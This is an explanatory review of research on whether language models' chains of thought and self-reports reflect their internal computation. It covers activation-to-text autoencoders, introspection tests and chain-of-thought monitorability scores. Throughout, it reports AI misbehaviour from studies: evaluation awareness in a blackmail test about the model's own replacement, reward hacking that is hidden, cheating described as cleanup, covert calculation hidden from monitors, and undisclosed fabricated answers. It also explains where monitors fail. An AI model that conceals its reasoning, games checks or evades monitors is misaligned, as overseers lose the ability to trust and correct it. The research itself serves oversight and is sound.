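Claude says it adds by carrying the 1, but it actually runs an estimate and a last-digit calculation side by side and combines them. The explanation is false even though the ceiling claim holds for it, since carrying the 1 is, if anything, simpler than what Claude does.

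A person who asks Claude how it got 95 wants to know about the internal states that produced 95, and as far as anyone can tell, those states did not include a carried 1. The explanation leaves out the method Claude used and describes the schoolbook method instead. The partiality claim presumably still holds for the states that produced the explanation, because they represented the schoolbook method and the explanation expressed part of that content.

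Chains of thought are a less clear case, because writing an argument for A can make A more likely, as Macar and colleagues found with unmentioned hints. The remarks about football would then have helped cause the answer, even though the model would never have written them without the pattern.

### Words as notes for the next step

In most of these examples, we assume that a model's words have their ordinary meaning and check whether they are true. Levy and colleagues also question that assumption. The solver in their whiteboard example keeps losing all memory and writes only to be able to continue. The board has to contain whatever is useful for the next step, but it doesn't have to record how the solver got this far.

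Written reasoning is like a bookmark, which marks where a reader should start again but doesn't show whether she read the earlier chapters carefully or skipped them. Different calculations can lead a model to write the same number, and a model could also do two steps in one pass and write down only the second. Levy and colleagues give the example of a program that computes the Catalan numbers two at a time and writes down only the second of each pair. By the time it reached 42, its page would show 1, 5 and 42, but not the other 1, the 2 or the 14.

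They go further and suggest that a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might not be a reconsideration. It could be a signal to later passes that stands for something else, as 24 stood for 14 in the program that added ten. They cite studies in which researchers trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and still give accurate answers. Those studies show that a model's words can depart from their usual meaning, but not that they usually do.

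But Levy and colleagues also suggest that the easiest notes for a model to use may be ones that people can read. A private code would go against the habits the model learned from ordinary language, and would take extra computation to write and read.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark the places where DeepSeek-R1 went back a step, reconsidered or announced a sudden realisation. These came up about 4.5 times per hundred steps in ordinary chains on the general knowledge questions, but only twice per hundred in chains where the probe had been confident throughout. So the model's expressions of doubt have some connection with doubt, but a loose one. When the researchers checked whether a reconsideration came shortly before or after a change in the probe's prediction, the results varied with the model, the set of questions and the definition of a change.

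### How people misread a model's reasoning

Even if a model uses words in their ordinary sense, people may misjudge how one part of its written reasoning influences another. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers could tell which earlier sentence in a chain of thought had influenced a later one. The researchers used chains that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 school-level mathematics problems. They removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the later sentence again. If the new sentence differed clearly in meaning from the original, they concluded that the missing sentence had influenced it. The models always chose the most probable token, so the differences did not come from random sampling.

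They then recruited people with university degrees, 80 of whom passed some checks on their attention, and gave each of them 50 multiple-choice questions. In one, the problem was how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The participants had to choose between four earlier sentences:

- a remark that James is doing sprints
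- a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- "Hmm, let me break this down step by step"
- a remark about first understanding the components

They also saw how the later sentence would have begun without the influential one. The right answer was the third option.

Participants got 29% of the questions right on average, compared with 25% for random guessing, and the best participant got 48%. Neither a scientific or technical background nor spending longer on a question made a significant difference. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was right only 40% of the time. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's chains and 20.9% on Qwen's. The Qwen score is below chance, which suggests that readers were looking for the wrong kind of sentence.

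The results may make readers look worse than they are. The restatement of the sprint problem is a natural choice because it contains the 60 metres. Removing it made little difference because the model could still find the distance in the question. A reader who chose it was wrong about the effect of deleting it, but not about where the distance came from. The test also counts changes that hardly affect the mathematics. In a problem about a dance class, removing "Let me calculate 25% of 16" led the model to begin with 0.25 instead of dividing 16 by 4, and both methods give 4.

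The problems were also easy enough that both models always solved them, so much of the text may have been unnecessary, as it was on Boppana's general knowledge questions. Levy and colleagues expect similar results on other kinds of problem but have not tested any. Their experiment is good evidence that people can't tell which sentences influence a model just by reading its chain of thought, but much weaker evidence that people misunderstand the calculation.

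### Steps the model cannot do without

The case for trusting a chain of thought is strongest when the calculation is too long for a single forward pass, so the model needs the text to complete it. The text must then contain information that later passes can use, and if the model writes it in ordinary language, a reader can use it too.

DeepSeek-R1's results on the graduate science questions fit this argument well. When Boppana and colleagues cut its chains off near the start, the model did little better than guess what its own final answer would be, so it evidently needed most of the text. And Gemini, which saw only the words, improved at almost the same rate as the probe, which had access to the activations. Whatever the text was contributing, a second reader could extract it without a private code. (That reader was another language model, so the result doesn't guarantee that a person would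 have done as well.)

For example, in one chain the model was asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe at first predicted the answer that would be right for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At the 38th step, the model wrote about how Python 3 differs from the older version. Its text and the probe's prediction then moved to a different answer at about the same time. A reader who believed the written reasoning would have been right about when the model changed its answer, and probably about why.

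The defence has limits even on hard problems. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.227 on the same science questions, so its text lagged behind its activations there too. Gemini also only had to identify which answer the text supported, which it could have done even if the chain's stated reasons were false.

A model also needs to write out its reasoning for fewer problems as it becomes more capable. Boppana and colleagues repeated their test on the general knowledge questions with smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The probe was accurate almost at once with the full model, which has 671 billion weights, but with the smallest, which has 1.5 billion, it started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. The small model had to work out in writing what the large one could apparently recall, so its written reasoning was a better guide to how it reached its answer.

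## Translating a model's internal states into words

If a model's words can omit or misstate what led to its answer, an obvious alternative is to skip the words and read the activations. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes an ambitious version of this, which he calls thought logging. A thought log would list a system's propositional attitudes over time. These are states such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting to win a game. Part of the log of a chess program might look like this:

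- Goal: to win the game.
- Judgement (80% confident): moving the queen to f8 wins.
- Goal: to move the queen to f8.

A translation would need to show how the active concepts are combined, not just list them. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The translation would also need to show the system's attitude toward the content, since believing that banks often refuse loans to some group is very different from having that as a goal.

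A complete log may be impossible. Someone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that either Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese, and we could add alternatives forever. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time, or only the most important ones. The log would also need new notation for any thoughts as alien as those that Cappelen and Dever imagine. If Burge was right that content depends partly on a thinker's surroundings, activations alone won't determine what every state is about. Even a very good log would therefore be selective, much as speech is according to the partiality claim.

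Older tools fall well short of this. A probe, like the one that found the Othello board, can detect only what researchers have decided to look for. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into items from a large learned dictionary. Many of these items are recognisable concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but the method mostly finds concepts rather than whole thoughts.

### Describing an activation in English

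In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented a method that produces sentences without anyone having to ask a question first. It uses two altered copies of the model under study:

1. The researchers record an activation, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.
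2. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short passages describing it.
3. The other copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original activation from it.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to make its rebuilt activations more accurate, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help it do so.

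This reward does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries of ordinary texts written by Claude Opus 4.5. For each summary, they asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where the text broke off. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from this style. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions became garbled even as the rebuilt activations improved.

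The standard score for the method is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, h̄ is the average activation, ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers, and E means the average over many activations. If guessing the average activation every time gives a mean squared error of 10, and guessing from the descriptions gives 3, the score is 0.7. After the training on summaries, the score was typically between 0.3 and 0.4, and by the end it was between 0.6 and 0.8.

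The score measures how well the numbers match, and some of those numbers may not represent anything. A score of 0.7 therefore does not mean that 70% of the sentences are true, or that they convey 70% of what the model was thinking. Each description also covers only one layer at one token.

The verbalizer doesn't receive the original text, so by the data processing inequality, its description can't carry more information about the text than the activation did. The description can still include invented details. Given an activation from a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The activation may well not have specified that chronicle, and under the ceiling claim, an expression shouldn't contain distinctions that the thought behind it lacked.

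### Editing a description to change a rhyme

One way to test a description is to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which the model normally followed with a line ending in "rabbit". The descriptions mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model began the second line.

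The researchers edited a description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, then added the difference to the model's own activation at the line break. The model then wrote, for example, that his hunger was "like a ferocious mouse". This worked about half the time. When the researchers made the change strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", in roughly equal numbers. Some lines came out strangely. When the researchers instead replaced the model's activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, the ending didn't change.

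The inserted word "mouse" might simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions and adjusted the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. But the setting is fragile, and the original behaviour did not seem to occur when the researchers used the public version of the model.

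### Suspicions the model does not state

Developers test models for bad behaviour, but a model may behave better if it realises it is being tested. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test. But one description of its activations read, "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

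To find out how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of Opus's responses and had another model check the descriptions for signs that Opus suspected a test. They counted a response as suspicious if even one of the 50 descriptions showed such a sign. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as suspicious. Opus never stated any suspicion on seven of those ten, and the blackmail test was the only one where it did so in more than 5% of responses.

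The 5% threshold is low. If the checking model wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of responses would count as suspicious by accident. The researchers applied the same procedure to 50 ordinary coding sessions and flagged two, or 4%. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the flags were not random. But with only 50 sessions, the true rate in ordinary use could be from under 1% to about 14%, so an evaluation that scores 6% may be no different.

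Better evidence comes from testing whether the score changes as expected. On all 11 evaluations where the researchers rewrote test questions to look like requests from real users, the score fell or stayed the same. On six evaluations, they also altered the model's activations using a pattern taken from a prompt stating that the model was being tested. The score rose when they added the pattern and fell when they subtracted it.

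The method can also miss suspicions that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, it found fewer suspicious responses than a search of the model's words did. A sample of 50 tokens from a long response can easily skip the relevant sentence, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to a stated suspicion didn't mention it. The absence of suspicion in the descriptions is therefore weak evidence that the model had none.

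Researchers could instead ask the model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the descriptions of its internal states because a model questioned later can draw conclusions it had not drawn at the time, and might lie.

### Whether the descriptions explain anything

A language model, the verbalizer, writes each description. The description comes directly from the verbalizer's own internal states and only indirectly from the states it describes, so here too the words can fail to match the thought. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, October 2026) makes a precise version of this objection.

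Šekrst and Geld imagine a state that is described as responding to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as being the model's decision to soften bad news. The first half of the description identifies the state, and the second half explains what it does. The reconstructor may need only the first half. If so, the description would score just as well without the second half, or with a false claim in its place, such as that the model is guessing the reader's social class. They compare this to a police line-up, where a witness can describe a man well enough to pick him out and still be wrong about what he did that night.

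A similar method, developed independently by the researcher Chalnev, provides some evidence for this. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes classified the same activations better. Chalnev concluded that the high figure mostly confirmed that the cycle worked and did not show that the descriptions were good.

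Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from the descriptions one at a time. Deleting true claims damaged the rebuilt activation more than deleting false ones did, which suggests the score has some connection with truth. But among the false claims, deleting those related to the text's subject did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld argue that the score therefore rewards closeness to the subject, which true claims usually have. All the deleted claims were about the text the model was reading, so the test provides no evidence about claims concerning the model's own reasons.

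They make a similar point about the suspicion results. A state that merely responded to artificial-sounding prompts would also become more active in evaluations and less active when researchers made the questions more realistic. The results from adding and subtracting a pattern are harder to explain this way, because the pattern came from a prompt that explicitly mentioned a test. But these results show only that the descriptions can reflect the idea of a test when researchers put it there.

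Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't ask anyone to trust a description by itself. They read the descriptions for general themes and give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, which are more often true. They also checked whether the verbalizer was using a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly reduced the score, so the reconstructor seems to rely on what the sentences ordinarily mean. They treat anything important as a hypothesis to test by other means. (The public announcement, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), was less cautious, and described activations as encoding "Claude's thoughts".)

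This approach has worked. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer, and a separate method of tracing causes inside the network confirmed this. The descriptions also referred to deception. Because these references appeared only at the misreported answer, the researchers took them to mean that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. That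 is a plausible interpretation of the descriptions, but not an independent check on them.

Šekrst and Geld reply that independent checks are easiest to find where they matter least. A search can turn up faulty training data, but nobody can look up whether a model secretly suspects it is being tested or is pursuing a hidden goal. A partial solution is to create a case where the truth is known. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring system and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents with access to the descriptions sometimes discovered the hidden motive without seeing the training data. But the result depended on which layer the descriptions came from, since those from a later layer mentioned particular flaws but not the scoring system.

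Another test, described in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives a model clerical tasks that it can't complete because a tool is broken, and selects the cases where it makes up an answer without disclosing this. The test then searches the descriptions of the model's internal states for phrases such as "mock license records", which would suggest that those states represent the answer as made up. The results varied so much with the random starting point of training that the researchers decided not to use the test to compare versions of the method.

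Šekrst and Geld suggest a check that takes fewer resources, based on the rhyme experiment. Researchers would edit the part of a description about what a state does and see whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it doesn't, the score is no evidence for that part. If it does, they can apply the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model and see whether it behaves as expected from the edited description. They would list each claim separately as a hypothesis until it passes.

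### Comparing internal states with the visible text

In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues tried to tell directly from a model's activations whether its chain of thought was faithful (*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*). Their method estimates which words an internal state makes a model more likely to write later. They applied it at many layers and at five stages of each chain, and counted the words in the visible text to put it on the same scale. On one set of questions, the internal and visible measures followed more similar paths in faithful chains than in unfaithful ones, especially towards the end.

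The detector uses only the internal measures. It was trained on chains already labelled faithful or unfaithful, either by people or through hint experiments. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful chains, was 74.9% with a small Qwen model and 73.7% with a small Llama model. Guessing would score 50%. Language models that judged the text alone averaged about 57% and 50%, but they were also small, and a stronger judge might do better.

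Wang and colleagues took the detector's activations from small Qwen and Llama models, but other models had written many of the chains. For those chains, the activations show how the small models processed the text rather than how it was produced. The detector may be good at flagging explanations that look detached from their questions, but it can't reveal a consideration that the model that wrote the chain used and left no trace of.

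### Asking the model about its own states

People can describe their thoughts without anyone reading their neurons, and perhaps models can too, to some extent. According to a summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic researchers reported in July 2026 that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing.

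It is hard to tell from conversation whether a model is reporting a state or repeating the sort of thing people say about themselves. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes. The model must not be able to infer the answer from its own earlier output. It must also somehow register that it is in the state before describing it. A model that says it is thinking about love only because something pushed it to write "love" does not meet this last condition, and Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models ever do.

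The main experiment plants a concept in the model and asks whether the model notices:

1. The researchers ask the model to tell them about a word, such as "bread", and record its activation just before it answers.
2. They subtract the average activation for other words. The remainder stands for the concept of bread.
3. In a new conversation, they tell the model that they may inject thoughts into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
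4. On some trials, they add the bread pattern to its activations as it replies.

To succeed, the model has to say that it detects a thought before it mentions the injected concept, and then name the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 did this about 20% of the time when the concept was injected at the best layer and strength. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials with nothing injected, though the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Injecting a concept did not make the model say yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, so a general bias toward yes doesn't explain the result.

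In one failed trial, the concept "ocean" was injected and the model denied detecting a thought, but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed". The concept had affected its words without the model reporting it. Even the successful reports included details nobody could check, such as how the thought felt, and Lindsey warns that the model may have invented them.

In another experiment, the researchers inserted "bread" as the model's own reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 called it an accident. When they also planted the concept of bread in its activations from before the reply, it accepted the word as intentional. The model was apparently checking its earlier internal state, not just guessing from the text. But it also said it had meant a word it never chose, much as Johansson's participants defended photographs they had turned down.

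### Follow-up experiments

Several groups have since found similar abilities in models that anyone can download. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how this works in Google's Gemma 3. Some internal features respond to the injection and suppress others that would make the model answer no. Naming the concept depends largely on different mechanisms in later layers, so a model can notice an injection without being able to name the concept.

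Training can hide a model's ability to detect injected thoughts as well as create it. Gemma detected 10.8% of injections at one strength, and 63.8% after researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, though false alarms also rose from zero to 7.3%. Detection may have improved because developers train models to deny having thoughts. But before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected.

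*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), by Lederman and Mahowald, also found that the models it tested could often tell that something was wrong but couldn't reliably identify the concept, and tended to guess common words. The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, though some evidence of introspection remained after the controls. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that including a document about introspection in the prompt improved one Qwen model's accuracy but lowered a Llama model's from 75.2% to 37.9%. Introspection that depends this much on the rest of the prompt would be hard to rely on in ordinary use.

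*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections and examines what that detection involves. A reader can notice a misprint without thinking about her own mind. Similarly, a model might be sensitive to an irregularity in its processing and describe it as a thought only because it was asked about thoughts.

### Whether this is introspection

In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that present models can't introspect at all. She criticises the view that a system introspects whenever it represents its own mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. In one test inspired by this view, a model writes a paragraph and then estimates its own "temperature", the setting that controls how random its word choices are.

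On her account, introspection needs a subject that persists while it examines itself, but a conversation with a model is a series of separate computations connected mainly by a written record. People who introspect also can't be mistaken about whose state they are reporting. Someone may mistake another feeling for hunger but can't sensibly wonder who is feeling it. A model that estimates its sampling temperature from a paragraph it wrote could do the same with another model's paragraph. Self-monitoring alone doesn't count as introspection either, since networked thermostats can track their readings and report them to the owner's phone.

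Zakharova doesn't discuss concept injection. Her objection to the temperature test has less force against it, because the planted pattern doesn't appear in any text and Lindsey excludes reports that the model could have inferred from its own words. Her other two arguments still apply, and they may well show that "introspection" is the wrong word.

Whether a model has a self to examine matters less for deciding whether to believe its reports. A thermostat has no self, yet its display can be a good guide to the temperature of a room. The problem with Opus 4.1 is that it seldom manages to report its internal states. If a thermostat showed a reading one time in five and was otherwise usually blank, its owner could take a reading seriously but could conclude almost nothing from a blank screen.

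## What can be inferred from a model's text

A model's text can be useful evidence even if readers don't assume that what it says is true. Readers tend to draw four conclusions from such text: that an elaborate text came from an elaborate process, that a simple text came from a simple one, that the reason a model gives is the reason it acted on, and that anything it doesn't mention played no part. Each holds under different conditions.

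### Elaborate text and simple text

An elaborate text is good evidence of an elaborate process if we count the model's whole run as the process and the model didn't copy the content. Readers can check for copying by asking the model new questions, as they would with a child who recites Euclid.

The process that writes a model's text may have little to do with how the model reaches its answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains an extreme example. Testers asked the model which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse", and told it not to think about the question in its chain of thought. The model wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk, a ceramic mug and dust floating in the air, then answered correctly. The skill it used to describe the room presumably played no part in finding the answer.

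The length of a text is weaker evidence still, because developers can control it. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained some small models to write roughly as many tokens as the prompt asked for. The length of the models' reasoning then depended on the requested length as well as on how hard the question was.

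Inferring a simple process from a simple text is riskier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a mathematics problem Astra could solve without writing any reasoning. According to OpenAI's card, Astra solved about half of the competition problems that would take a person 31 minutes. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached the same success rate only on problems that would take a person 3.6 minutes. AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high, because the model may have seen some of the problems in training. So an answer that is just a number may result from work that would take a person half an hour.

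We can infer a simple process from a short answer only if other evidence shows that the model couldn't have done much without writing. Opaque serial depth limits only how many steps a model can take in a row without writing. Such limits also differ between models, so anyone who had used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge how much work a one-line answer could involve would have underestimated Astra.

### Stated reasons

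If a model acted on the reason it gives, its answer should change when the relevant facts change. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a measure called normalised simulatability gain. It works like this:

1. A model reads a description of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers find another patient in the same medical dataset who differs in one or two respects, such as age.
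3. Five other models predict what the first model will say about the second patient. They do this once without seeing the explanation and once with it.
4. The researchers compare the predictions with what the first model actually says.

If A₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and A₁ is their accuracy with it, then

gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Suppose accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. It could have risen by at most 30 percentage points, so the gain is 10/30, or 33%. A gain of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it misled the predictors.

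Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped, reducing the predictors' mistakes by 11% to 37%.

However, most of this gain didn't depend on the model explaining itself. The researchers also gave the predictors explanations by a model from a different family (for example, GPT-5 instead of Claude 4.5) that had given the same answer. For the Claude 4.5 models, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with the other models'. In all five model families, an outsider's explanation provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain. The remaining tenth is some evidence that models know things about themselves that outsiders don't. But the explanations mostly conveyed what a well-informed outsider would have said,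 as did those of the students who explained their reactions to *Rabbit, Run*.

Explanations can also be badly misleading. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should carry straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry straight on, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Neither answer looks suspicious by itself, but together they show that the principle can't have been the whole reason.

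The average gain was only 6% on the moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on diabetes. Part of the shortfall comes from models sometimes answering the same question differently, rather than from the explanations. The gain for Qwen3-32B was 35.6%, but even a predictor that always gave the model's usual answer would have achieved only 77.8%.

In all of these questions, the model chose between two options based on a short list of facts. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied a similar test to unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. The two models' explanations didn't help the predictors, even when the predictor was as capable as Claude Opus 4.8. Training the models to explain themselves didn't consistently help either, because their explanations became confident and specific about what would change their behaviour but were often wrong.

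A stated reason is most trustworthy when a model makes many similar decisions and someone has checked that its answers change as the reason implies they should. It is least trustworthy when a model has done something strange, although people often most want an explanation in those cases.

### What silence is worth

Suppose we want to know whether a hint influenced a model's answer, and before reading its reasoning we think the chances are even. Suppose also that the model mentions a hint 25% of the time when it has used it, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, and 1% of the time when it hasn't. (The 1% is an assumption for the sake of the example.) By Bayes' rule,

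P(used | mentioned) = (0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 96%

P(used | not mentioned) = (0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 43%

In 200 such runs, the model would use the hint in 100 and mention it in 25 of those. It would also mention the hint in one of the 100 runs where it didn't use it. A mention would therefore raise the probability that the model used the hint from 50% to about 96% (25 of 26 runs), while the lack of a mention would lower it only to about 43% (75 of 174). For the lack of a mention to lower the probability to 5%, the model would have to mention the hints it used about 95% of the time.

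The value of a mention depends heavily on the assumption that the model mentions only 1% of the hints it ignores. If it mentioned 10% of them, a mention would raise the probability that it used the hint only to 71%. The starting probability matters too. Even at the 1% rate, if the model used such hints in only one run in a hundred, a mention would raise the probability from 1% to about 20%, so most mentions would be of hints it had ignored.

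Reading more chains of thought for the same question can give better evidence of whether a model used a hint that it doesn't mention. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model used the hint, and that if it did, each chain has an independent 25% chance of mentioning it. If ten chains all omit the hint, the probability that the model used it falls to about 5%. But the chains may not be independent. If a model almost never mentions a certain kind of hint, as with the black squares in Zaman and Srivastava's experiment, ten chains that omit it are little more informative than one.

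When a model could hardly have done a piece of work without writing it down, the lack of any trace in its text is good evidence that it didn't do the work. OpenAI asked Astra to solve a hard mathematics problem secretly while it worked on a programming task, and to hide the numerical answer in its code. The researchers chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always noticed the mathematics. If such a monitor finds no sign of a calculation this long, the model probably didn't do it.

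A model needs little reasoning to decide to take a shortcut. AISI reports that every model it has tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that models often did so without reasoning about it in their chains of thought. In those cases, a reader who concluded from the chain of thought that the model hadn't cheated would have been wrong.

Readers also need to see all of the reasoning. When AISI tested Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that AISI should have received were missing, so they provided no evidence about what the model was thinking.

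### Faithful text and useful text

The attendant who always lies about the parcel gives answers that are unfaithful to what she knows, but a listener who knows that she always lies can still infer it from them. A text can also be faithful without being useful to a reader who doesn't understand it. Faithfulness depends on how a text relates to the process behind it, while monitorability also depends on who is reading and what they want to find out.

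In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) use two case studies to argue that researchers should not treat evidence of faithfulness as evidence of monitorability, or vice versa.

In the first, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion weights looked for security flaws in computer code. The researchers found a direction in its activations that was associated with identifying a flaw. When they removed the information along that direction, the model changed its verdict on 15 of 59 tasks, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This suggests that the internal state associated with the written step helped produce the answer, though the difference is close to what could occur by chance.

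The researchers then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to judge whether the analyses were right. They gave the jury the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. Its verdicts matched the human labels in only 42% of cases, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53%. In one case, DeepSeek wrote that hidden characters in a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. The flaw didn't exist, because all the functions involved stop at the same character, but the jury judged the analysis correct.

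In the second study, a model answered factual questions that came with a hint that an expert favoured a wrong answer. On 22 selected cases, a GPT-5.4 monitor correctly identified every answer that the hint had changed, but seven attempts failed to find a specific place in the network that controlled the effect. About 73% of the chains of thought mentioned the expert, but nobody could show that the mention reflected how the hint had worked.

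Neither study separates the two properties cleanly. The jury had to judge whether an analysis was correct, not whether it described the model's thinking, and a perfectly faithful record of a mistake can fool someone who makes the same mistake. As Li and colleagues point out, the monitor in the second study didn't need the reasoning, since the changed answers were all wrong and the others all right. Someone could easily draw the wrong lesson from these studies. For example, a developer who blamed the jury's failure on unfaithful reasoning might train the model to write longer explanations, when the problem was that the jury didn't know enough about security.

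Li and colleagues propose that researchers list each step between their evidence and their conclusion and state whether they tested or assumed it. Suppose a university uses DeepSeek as a tutor and wants to know whether it defers to false claims of authority. The second study supports using the monitor to flag answers that a hint changed, in cases like those tested, but not presenting the chain of thought to students as an account of how the tutor reached its answer.

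### Measuring monitorability

In 2025, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to score how well a monitor can detect an influence on a model's answer by reading only its chain of thought. Lewis-Lim and colleagues explain that no one can tell whether a hint caused a particular answer, because the model might have given it anyway. Guan's method therefore estimates how many answers the hint caused.

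Suppose a model answers C 20% of the time without a hint and 60% of the time with a hint that favours C. The hint adds 40 percentage points, so it must account for at least 40/60, or two-thirds, of the C answers in the runs with the hint. A good monitor should flag at least that share of them. Its detection score is the share it flags divided by two-thirds, capped at 1, so a monitor that flags half of them scores 0.75.

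A monitor could get a perfect detection score by flagging everything, so the measure also counts correct silences. Let N₀ be the share of runs without the hint that the monitor correctly leaves alone. Let N₁ be the same share for runs in which the model saw the hint but didn't give the hinted answer. Then

monitorability = detection score × √(N₀ × N₁)

If N₀ is 1 and N₁ is 0.81, the result is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. A monitor scores zero if it always flags the hint or never flags it.

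OpenAI used this approach to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, and added tests in which the monitor had to work out what steps the model had taken or whether it had cheated. A monitor that saw only the chain of thought did worse with Astra at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less reasoning and sometimes none. On many tasks the gap narrowed when the researchers compared chains of similar length.

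On some tasks the gap remained. When the researchers added a patient's opinion to a medical question, Astra's answers shifted, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent argument for the new answer. Its final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. This was surprising because people usually expect a model to be more open in its private reasoning than in its reply, and Young found that pattern with simpler hints.

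On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a way of cheating as ordinary code cleanup, while GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing a restriction. A monitor that looks for admissions will find fewer in Astra's reasoning, even though both models do much the same thing.

More reasoning can also make a monitor less accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes tried out a forbidden shortcut and then abandoned it, and the monitor flagged some of these runs as cheating even though the finished work was honest.

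### How training changes the evidence

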